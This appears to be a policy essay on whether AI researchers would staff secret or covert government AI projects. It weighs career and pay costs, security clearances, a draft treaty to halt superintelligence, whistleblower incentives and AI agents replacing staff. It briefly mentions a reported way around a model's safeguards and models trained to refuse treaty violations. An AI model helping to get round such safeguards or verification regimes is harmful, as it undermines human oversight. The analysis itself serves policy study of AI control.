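Of the researchers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. These choices suggest that researchers were not leaving mainly to publish, since universities or open companies would have suited that goal better. Meta added its extra review during that year. LeCun has criticized the increasingly closed strategies of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to SBS Swiss Business School (2026). Anthropic publishes a good deal of research on AI safety, but neither it nor OpenAI explains in detail how it trains its best models.

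Anthropic also had the highest ratio of arrivals to departures in Zeki's figures. In 2025 it hired 22 people for every one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Growth explains part of this difference. If two labs of 100 people each lose 10 a year, and one hires 30 while the other hires 150, their ratios are 3 to 1 and 15 to 1, even though staff are equally likely to leave either lab.

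A rough correction is possible. Zeki puts the average annual growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 at 152 percent for Anthropic and 97 percent for OpenAI. If they grew at those rates in 2025, Anthropic lost about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI lost about 21:

Anthropic: 152 / (22 − 1) ≈ 7

OpenAI: 97 / (5.7 − 1) ≈ 21

So Anthropic's high ratio probably came from keeping more of its staff as well as from growth. Its secrecy about how it trains its models evidently did not drive many people away.

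Researchers who wanted to publish had alternatives, because open research was thriving while the frontier labs were restricting publication. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of papers at five leading AI conferences rose from 1,206 in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024, and that the share of experimental papers that came with both code and data rose from 11 to 64 percent. Many of the labs' staff could have found jobs in open research.

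However, researchers who made these moves may still care about publishing, because universities can rarely match the pay or computing power of a frontier lab. Suppose a DeepMind researcher would give up $200,000 a year for the right to publish freely, but a university offers her $800,000 a year less than Anthropic does. She will go to Anthropic even though she values publishing. Equity at a frontier lab can also be worth many times the extra pay that the median PhD candidate in Sauermann and Roach's survey wanted for giving up publishing.

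The figures also leave out people who never joined a lab. The chief executive of one AI start-up told BuzzFeed News that some researchers would never join Apple because of its secrecy. Nolan's article also does not break down the other 40 percent of people who left DeepMind, some of whom started companies and some of whom may have gone to universities.

### How AI researchers stay visible without papers

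AI employers have several ways to tell how good a researcher is, even one who has published little for years, and this makes it easier to move from one secretive lab to another.

People can test a commercial model without knowing how the lab built it, so public websites rank models from secretive companies too. When Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals in late 2025, people in the industry knew that Noam Shazeer was one of Gemini's leaders. OpenAI hired him in June 2026 without needing a paper from him on how the model worked.

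Labs also name their staff in reports on new models. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training data, but listed who worked on and led each part. A young engineer on that list could show it to any employer. The lists have become less informative as they have grown. Google's first Gemini report had more than a thousand authors, so being listed mostly shows that Google hired the person, which still helps if employers trust Google's hiring standards. Apple's early blog posts credited only teams, so researchers could not use them to show their individual work.

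Researchers also give talks, appear on podcasts and post on social media. When a company releases a model, its staff often say online which part they worked on. Managers usually tolerate this because it advertises the product and helps with recruitment. A clever answer to a technical question on a public forum can show ability without revealing anything about the company's methods.

Former colleagues are probably the most useful source of information. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes the frontier labs as one closely connected system that hires from the same small pool of people. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, for example, and many of them could say which old colleagues are worth hiring. Lilian Weng, who left OpenAI and cofounded the start-up Thinking Machines, reportedly returned in 2026 to OpenAI, where people already knew her work. Jumper's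 move shows how quickly one hire can lead to others.

Former colleagues can also describe skills that papers don't show. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* reports that labs want people with good judgment about which ideas to pursue and experience running enormous experiments. A paper usually presents the experiment that worked, but someone who sat in the same meetings also knows who predicted that the others would fail.

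Pang's case suggests how well this works. Apple had kept nearly all his team's work secret, so outsiders saw a company that was behind in AI, yet Meta reportedly offered him one of the largest pay packages in the industry. But he had already spent 15 years at Google, and most of the famous examples had a similar advantage. Shazeer had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, and Jumper had a Nobel Prize. Rivals would find it much harder to notice someone who joined a lab at 25 and spent three years cleaning data for a model the company never released.

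Zeki's study shows how visible ordinary staff are. Zeki listed 20,900 people at ten AI companies, with their employers, types of job and areas of expertise, without any inside information, and recruiters can do the same.

### What a classified project would remove

Researchers on a classified AI project would lose most of these ways of being seen, even if the project's existence were public. The table is based on the usual rules for classified work.

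| How researchers stay visible | At a frontier AI lab | On a classified project | On a covert project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named product | Anyone can use and test it | Only people with a clearance can, unless the government releases a version | Outsiders do not know it exists |
| Model report with names | Public, with few methods | Only cleared readers see it | Only people in the compartment see it |
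| Talks and social media | Many topics, within company limits | Unclassified topics, often after official review | Nothing about the project |
| Public job profile | Employer, title and often the product | Employer and general field | A vague or misleading entry, or none |
| Former colleagues at other employers | Can recommend people and discuss their skills | Can recommend people in general terms | Cannot mention what they did together |

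Losing the public product would probably matter most. If a researcher claims to have helped build the best model in the world, an employer can now check that in minutes. If the model were secret, the employer would have to trust the researcher and a few references.

Personal networks would survive best, because researchers would remember who had impressed them, but compartments would still weaken those networks. At Apple in about 2015, managers might tell five people in a team of ten about a project and keep it from the other five, a former engineer told BuzzFeed News. A classified project could legally enforce the same rule, and for longer, so researchers might share an office for years without learning how good their colleagues were.

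A researcher's reputation would also go out of date. Five years after she joined the project, people at other labs would know only how good she had been with methods that the field had probably abandoned.

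## Would these costs keep researchers out of a secret AI project?

Most researchers would give up a great deal by leaving a frontier AI lab for secret government work. How many would refuse depends on who runs the project and whether it is legal. A lawful classified program would have to compete with the labs for staff. A covert project that broke an international agreement would also need staff willing to take part in a crime. Where a government can order scientists to work, the losses may be just as heavy and deter almost nobody.

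### Three kinds of secret project

A lawful classified AI program would probably resemble the American nuclear weapons laboratories. The government would acknowledge the program, so staff could name their employer and explain the gap in their record. They could not publish most of their work, would get no equity, and would be subject to prepublication review for life, but they could resign.

Staff on a covert project that broke an agreement could not explain their work to outsiders. Yu Min won a national prize after his work was declassified, but disclosing this project would give prosecutors evidence. However, the project would compete with fewer open careers than it first seems, because an agreement strict enough to make it illegal would also have stopped the labs' most lucrative research.

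A government that can compel scientists to work on a project does not need to make the job attractive. Soviet officials, for example, refused some scientists exit visas, so those scientists could not escape the restrictions by moving abroad. Compelled scientists can still do mediocre work, and managers may struggle to catch them because, as Dasgupta and David observed, nobody can see how hard a scientist is thinking. But compulsion does not always produce bad science. After 1945, Soviet authorities took German nuclear specialists to the Soviet Union. Some had little choice about going, and several of the group later won Soviet State Prizes for their work on uranium.

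| Cost to the researcher | Lawful classified program | Covert project that breaks an agreement | State that compels its scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost publications and credit | Heavy, with some hope of declassification | Heavy, and disclosure would be dangerous | Heavy, though the state may give honors later |
| Ability hidden from other employers | Partly, since staff can explain the gap | Almost completely | Matters less if the state also controls later jobs |
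| Lost equity | Heavy | Lighter if the agreement has already shrunk the labs | Depends on what private companies pay |
| Limits on travel | Moderate | Heavy, with a risk of arrest abroad | Often heavy, even for people outside the project |
| Risk of prison for joining | None | Possible | Falls mainly on those who refuse |
| Freedom to say no | Yes | Usually | Little or none |

### What it would cost to match a lab's pay

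In this illustration with assumed round numbers, a researcher at a frontier AI lab earns $1 million a year, $400,000 in cash and $600,000 in equity. The government matches the cash but cannot offer equity. Giving up publication costs her between nothing and $250,000 a year. A quarter of the PhD candidates in Sauermann and Roach's survey put the cost at nothing, and the higher figure applies Stern's widely quoted 25 percent to her whole income. She also expects to earn less after the project, because other employers will not be able to judge her work. Spread over her years on the project, that loss comes to $200,000 a year.

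| Yearly loss | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Lost publication | $0 | $250,000 |
| Lower pay afterwards | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Total for one researcher | $800,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Total for 500 researchers | $400 million | $525 million |

The high estimate probably counts some of the damage to her later pay twice. Equity is also risky, and many people would accept less than $600,000 in guaranteed cash over shares that might be worth that much. But an average of $1 million leaves out the highest-paid researchers. If 20 of the 500 could get a package like the $200 million one Meta reportedly offered Ruoming Pang, and earned it over four years, those 20 alone would cost $1 billion a year.

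Paying 500 researchers for their losses would add between half and two-thirds to the annual cost of the chips in a very large data center. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the price of 16 H100s, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the data center's 100,000 chips would cost about $3.1 billion, or nearly $800 million a year if they lasted four years, before electricity and buildings. The increase would be proportionally smaller for a government with several such sites.

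The pay gap can also be compared with the cost of the AI that researchers use in their daily work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how much its researchers use agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at the prices customers pay. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. In a group of 500 with the same habits, the top 50 would use at least $23,000 each and the next 200 at least $2,400 each. That is at least $1.6 million a day, or about $400 million over 250 working days, the same as the low estimate of the pay gap. Running the agents presumably costs OpenAI less than its list prices, but the $400 million also leaves out the much larger job of training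 new models.

A government that can afford the computers for a secret AI project can probably afford the researchers too. Civil service pay scales might forbid high enough salaries, but a private contractor could pay them out of a government budget. Higher pay would attract researchers whose objection is financial but not those who would refuse any salary, and a project that needs particular experts could fail if those experts refuse.

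### Researchers who refuse on principle

OpenAI's staff faced a mild version of this choice in early 2026, when the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified settings. At least two senior people then resigned, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Mint. Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw hardware in the robotics division, wrote that she was leaving over the contract. Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research, left for Anthropic. The article says both cited values and principles, but the quoted parts of Schwarzer's post praise his future colleagues and Anthropic's values and do not mention the Pentagon. He also wanted to return to doing research himself.

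Kalinowski's case is the clearer one, and even she did not reject military work, writing that AI "has an important role in national security". She objected to surveillance of Americans without a judge's approval and to weapons that could kill without human authorization, and thought the company had deliberated too little about both. A classified program with firm limits on those uses might have kept her. But she would have had to trust that the limits held, because compartmentalization would have prevented her from checking other teams' work.

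OpenAI's managers took the discontent seriously. Sam Altman said that the rush to get a deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He answered questions in public and negotiated additions to the contract. Schwarzer resigned the next day. OpenAI maintains that the agreement rules out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Anthropic also had a Pentagon contract and was trying to add safeguards on the same two subjects when the talks collapsed. The Trump administration then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Thirty-seven employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, so the signers amount to less than 1 percent of that number. Many others may have agreed but kept quiet, though signing a brief is also a much smaller sacrifice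 than giving up a job.

Some researchers turn down money for the sake of a mission. Meta's offers in 2025 drew "several dozen" people from OpenAI but very few from Anthropic, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had told his staff, "you're here for the mission". However, he was praising his own company, and the people who stayed held shares that became extremely valuable the following year, so they may not have lost any money by staying.

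Few of these researchers seem to object to secrecy itself. Most of those who recently left DeepMind, which had tightened its publication rules, joined other labs that hide their main methods. They object to particular uses of AI or particular leaders, and such objections can also lead people toward government work. A researcher who thinks private companies are racing recklessly might prefer to have the most powerful models in a state laboratory.

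### Foreign researchers a secret project might exclude

A government may turn away more researchers than would refuse to join a secret AI project. American security clearances normally go only to citizens, and many of the people who build American AI are foreign. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The share without American citizenship must be smaller, because many immigrants become citizens and some Americans study abroad.

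Foreign staff can suddenly lose access to their own work. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person, even one in the United States, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards.

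*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that late in the month the department allowed a list of trusted organizations to use Mythos 5 and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, but Just Security warns that this decision applied only to those two models. It adds that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

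American export rules that predate modern AI treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country. Defense contractors and chip makers therefore vet their foreign staff and restrict what each may see. The Just Security article recommends the same for AI labs, with the closest checks on the few people who could copy a model or disable its safeguards. The hardest cases would be Chinese nationals, who are the largest group of foreign-trained elite researchers and may each need an individual license for controlled work. Under the separate rules for military technology, US policy is to deny them licenses.

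These limits may also discourage people who are never excluded. A Chinese researcher in California who saw colleagues lose access overnight has a reason to consider jobs elsewhere, including in China, which is recruiting.

A government that badly wanted foreign experts could make exceptions to its rules. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he built the first nuclear reactor for the Manhattan Project in 1942, while the United States was at war with Italy.

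### Patriotism and fear of a rival

Fermi and his colleagues joined the Manhattan Project partly because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Yu Min agreed at once to work on China's hydrogen bomb. None of them had multimillion-dollar stock awards to give up, so their willingness is weak evidence of what today's researchers would do for a government salary. It does suggest that researchers who believed their country was in danger would care less about losing papers, credit and freedom to travel than they do now.

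War also limits scientists' alternatives. In 1942 many physicists could choose only between secret projects, and a scientist who refused them all might have ended up in the army. Pay worked better with people whose other prospects were poor. After the war, the United States hired German rocket engineers through the secret Project Overcast, which Scher and colleagues cite as an example of a state controlling scientists by paying them well. These engineers came from a ruined country, and some had reason to fear investigation, so they had fewer alternatives than a frontier AI researcher with several job offers.

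Whether refusals would matter depends on how many people have the skills the project needs. As a rough calculation, suppose that 4,000 technical staff work at American frontier labs, that 35 percent of them cannot get a clearance because they are not citizens, and that a quarter of the rest would refuse whatever the pay. That would leave 1,950 people, nearly four times as many as a project of 500 would need. But if only 300 of the 4,000 know how to build a frontier model, the same assumptions would leave 146 of those experts.

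The smaller number is plausible. David Luan, who led an Amazon AI lab, guessed in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to spend the huge computing budget that a frontier model needs, according to Scher and colleagues. If a secret project needed most of those 150, a few dozen refusals could cripple it. But most large projects need only a few such people to lead several hundred ordinary good engineers. A secret project like that could withstand many more refusals, and a patriotic appeal might persuade the few people it needed.

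### What an international ban would add

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until they can do so safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computing power anyone may use to train a model. The treaty would also ban research that makes training much more efficient or enforcement harder, and each government would have to set penalties heavy enough to deter its own researchers. Their institute campaigns for such a halt, so it has reason to hope one could work, but Scher and colleagues admit that governments are not yet willing to agree to it.

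*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates the number of experts by counting the people named in reports on six models from American and Chinese companies, which list 2,708 names in total. It raises the figure to about 5,000 because companies such as Anthropic and xAI publish no comparable lists, and it estimates that only a few hundred of these people are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions have some basic technical knowledge of AI. The paper settles on tens of thousands as a reasonable number to watch. The reports probably name many people who made small contributions, so the number who could restart frontier research in secret may be much lower.

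A small group of experts is easier to monitor and interview, and the draft treaty would allow both. The group would also be easier to recruit for a covert project, especially if the ban had put its members out of work. Scher and colleagues recognize this danger and point to the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere.

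In the cost illustration above, a ban could remove most of the $600,000 equity loss, since shares in a lab barred from building better models would be worth much less. Researchers would also lose less by giving up publication, because no one could lawfully publish better training methods. A covert project might then have to compensate each researcher for only $200,000 to $450,000 a year. Career costs would therefore be a weaker deterrent under a ban, and fear of punishment would have to take their place.

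The risk of punishment could add a lot to the pay researchers would ask for. A researcher who thinks she has a 5 percent chance each year of going to prison, and who would want $20 million to accept the sentence, would ask for another $1 million a year. That is about as much as all the career costs in the original illustration. A researcher who would not go to prison for any sum would refuse to join.

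The draft treaty leaves punishment to each country, and a government that ran a covert project would be unlikely to prosecute its own staff. The threat of punishment would therefore deter researchers only if they feared prosecution by a later government or arrest in another country. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity, which could expose researchers to prosecution abroad. Scher also wants world leaders to declare publicly that joining such a project is a serious offense even if a superior orders it. These measures would deter people who hope to travel or emigrate more than those who expect to spend their lives at home under official protection.

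Criminal penalties would work better against companies and independent researchers, because most of them want to obey the law and investors would not fund an illegal business. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls the figure informal and speculative and gives no calculation for it, and it depends on people believing that governments will enforce the ban. It also covers everyone's effort, so most of the fall could come from companies shutting down their research while a state's covert project continued.

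Even if the guess is right, a covert project might still find people to hire. One percent of 5,000 technical staff is 50 people, and 10 percent is 500, the size of the project in the cost illustration. These people would not all work for one government, and some would be amateurs making slow progress.

### Colleagues who might report the project

Anyone who joined a covert project would also have to trust its other members not to report it. The draft treaty would protect people who report violations, void nondisclosure agreements that barred them from doing so, and offer them and their families asylum. Scher suggests also paying these informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud. That program gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in penalties, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government caught violating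 the treaty would probably not pay a fine, so someone would have to fund the rewards in advance. Scher and colleagues also worry that countries might object if other countries paid their citizens to betray them.

Suppose each of 500 staff has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting the project in any year. The chance that at least one person reports it is 39 percent in the first year and 92 percent over five years. A recruit who worked this out might well decline the job, no matter how good the pay was.

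The history of Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center where Colossus operated, is a reason to doubt the calculation. Thousands of people worked there, and they largely kept its secrets for about 30 years. If each had had a 1 in 1,000 chance of talking in any year, the story would almost certainly have come out within months. But they believed in their work, and the law punished disclosure. People on a project that their government had promised not to run might be less willing to keep quiet, particularly if they thought it could kill everyone.

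Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective. They base this on precedent, because nobody has tried either method on a secret AI project. Some of the precedents are weak. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows quick inspections of any suspicious site, but no country has yet requested one.

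Asylum might help most where governments compel scientists to work, because people who cannot refuse may still be able to escape. A 1949 US law allowed the CIA to bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 US law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. Both numbers are small, but losing a few dozen people could badly hurt a project that depended on a few hundred.

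### How missing papers exposed the atomic bomb

Scientists who stop publishing lose credit, and their silence can also alert a foreign government. The best-known case involves Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. He became an air force lieutenant after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and he tried to keep up with uranium research in his spare time. He noticed that foreign journals had stopped publishing articles on the subject, though they had done so regularly before the war. According to the biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he concluded that foreign governments had made the subject secret because they were building an atomic bomb. He wrote to the physicist Igor Kurchatov, to Sergei Kaftanov, who was responsible for science at the State Defense Committee, and to Joseph Stalin.

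The Linda Hall Library, a science library in Missouri, says that he found no paper on fission from Britain, the United States or Germany in two years. Some details of its account are unreliable, since one of the journals it says he read did not exist until 1958. But he was right about Britain and the United States, where scientists had stopped publishing on fission.

Flyorov's letters probably did not start the Soviet bomb project on their own. Soviet spies had reported the British and American work soon after the invasion, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*. A note in the University of Maryland Digital Archive says that both his scientists and intelligence reports prompted Stalin to begin a small program in late 1942 or early 1943. Kurchatov led it, and Flyorov worked on it. British and American secrecy had unintentionally helped persuade Flyorov to volunteer for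 secret work himself.

Missing papers are strong evidence when many groups stop publishing at once. If each of ten groups working on a subject has a 30 percent chance of publishing nothing in a given year, one group's silence means very little. But if the groups were independent, all ten would publish nothing in the same year by chance only about once in 170,000 years. War could also stop them all from publishing by sending everyone to work on radar, so Flyorov had to judge whether uranium itself was the reason.

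Today, an observer could infer much less from a missing AI paper. Companies already keep their best methods secret, and Miserocchi and colleagues found that researchers publish much less after joining a top firm. A language-model specialist who stops publishing has therefore probably just changed jobs. After a ban, nobody could lawfully publish better training methods, so the absence of such papers would be normal.

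Inspectors might then learn more from missing people than from missing papers. The draft treaty would let them check where researchers with relevant experience now work. This looks feasible, since Zeki Data tracked specialists' employers using only public information. Researchers with no visible job would attract attention, and anyone considering a covert project would have to expect questions from foreign governments as well as future employers. Scher adds that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already examines scientific publications for signs of undeclared work. The same method might catch researchers who published banned work because they disagreed with the ban.

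### AI that replaces some of the researchers

These costs deter human researchers, so they would matter less if a project could do most of its research with AI. OpenAI's November figures suggest this is becoming easier. In October, its agents worked without human help and completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). In a poll of 28 OpenAI researchers, 27 said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a 2024 model and a mid-career human engineer.

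If agents could take over 46 percent of the work on a 500-person project, it would need 270 people. In the cost illustration, the yearly pay gap would fall to between $216 million and $284 million. The project could also go ahead despite more refusals, and would have fewer members who might report it.

The figures do not yet support that much. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. The tasks they keep may also be the hardest, so completing 46 percent of delegated tasks does not mean a project could do without 46 percent of its staff. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs, 43 percent for building research infrastructure and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar reports that agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, and that work that looks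 finished can contain serious mistakes.

An earlier OpenAI report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), found that by mid-August agents were putting in about three workdays for every human workday, and that people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. Those skills belong to a small group of experts and would be the hardest for a covert project to replace.

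AI has begun to contribute ideas as well as labor. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI's researchers on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers on later stages of training still credited people with every idea they named. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

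So far, automation mostly replaces the staff who would be easiest to recruit. A government could already find several hundred competent engineers, and agents would let it hire fewer. The few dozen people with the best judgment would become more important, because each could direct more work. If they refused to join, a project with thousands of agents might run many experiments without knowing which were worth running.

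That would change if AI could also choose the problems and judge the results. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Scher argues that most AI research now needs both human experts and computing power, but that once AI is good enough, the research will need only computing power. Governments could then no longer count on scientists' reluctance to work in secret. To stop a secret project, they would have to control chips and access to the most capable models instead.

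The career costs would also shrink if AI did most research in five years' time. Giving up publications and a visible record hurts a researcher mainly because they lead to later research jobs, and fewer of those jobs would exist. A 26-year-old deciding today whether to join a secret project cannot be sure that the open research career she would give up will still exist.

AI models might provide some of the restraint that now comes from people. Scher and Thiergart suggest that developers could design AI systems to refuse work that violates international agreements. They think this is probably feasible, after a few years of research, for systems as capable as those of 2024, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. Whoever trains the model would also have to cooperate, and a government already breaking the agreement could train its own model without this restriction.
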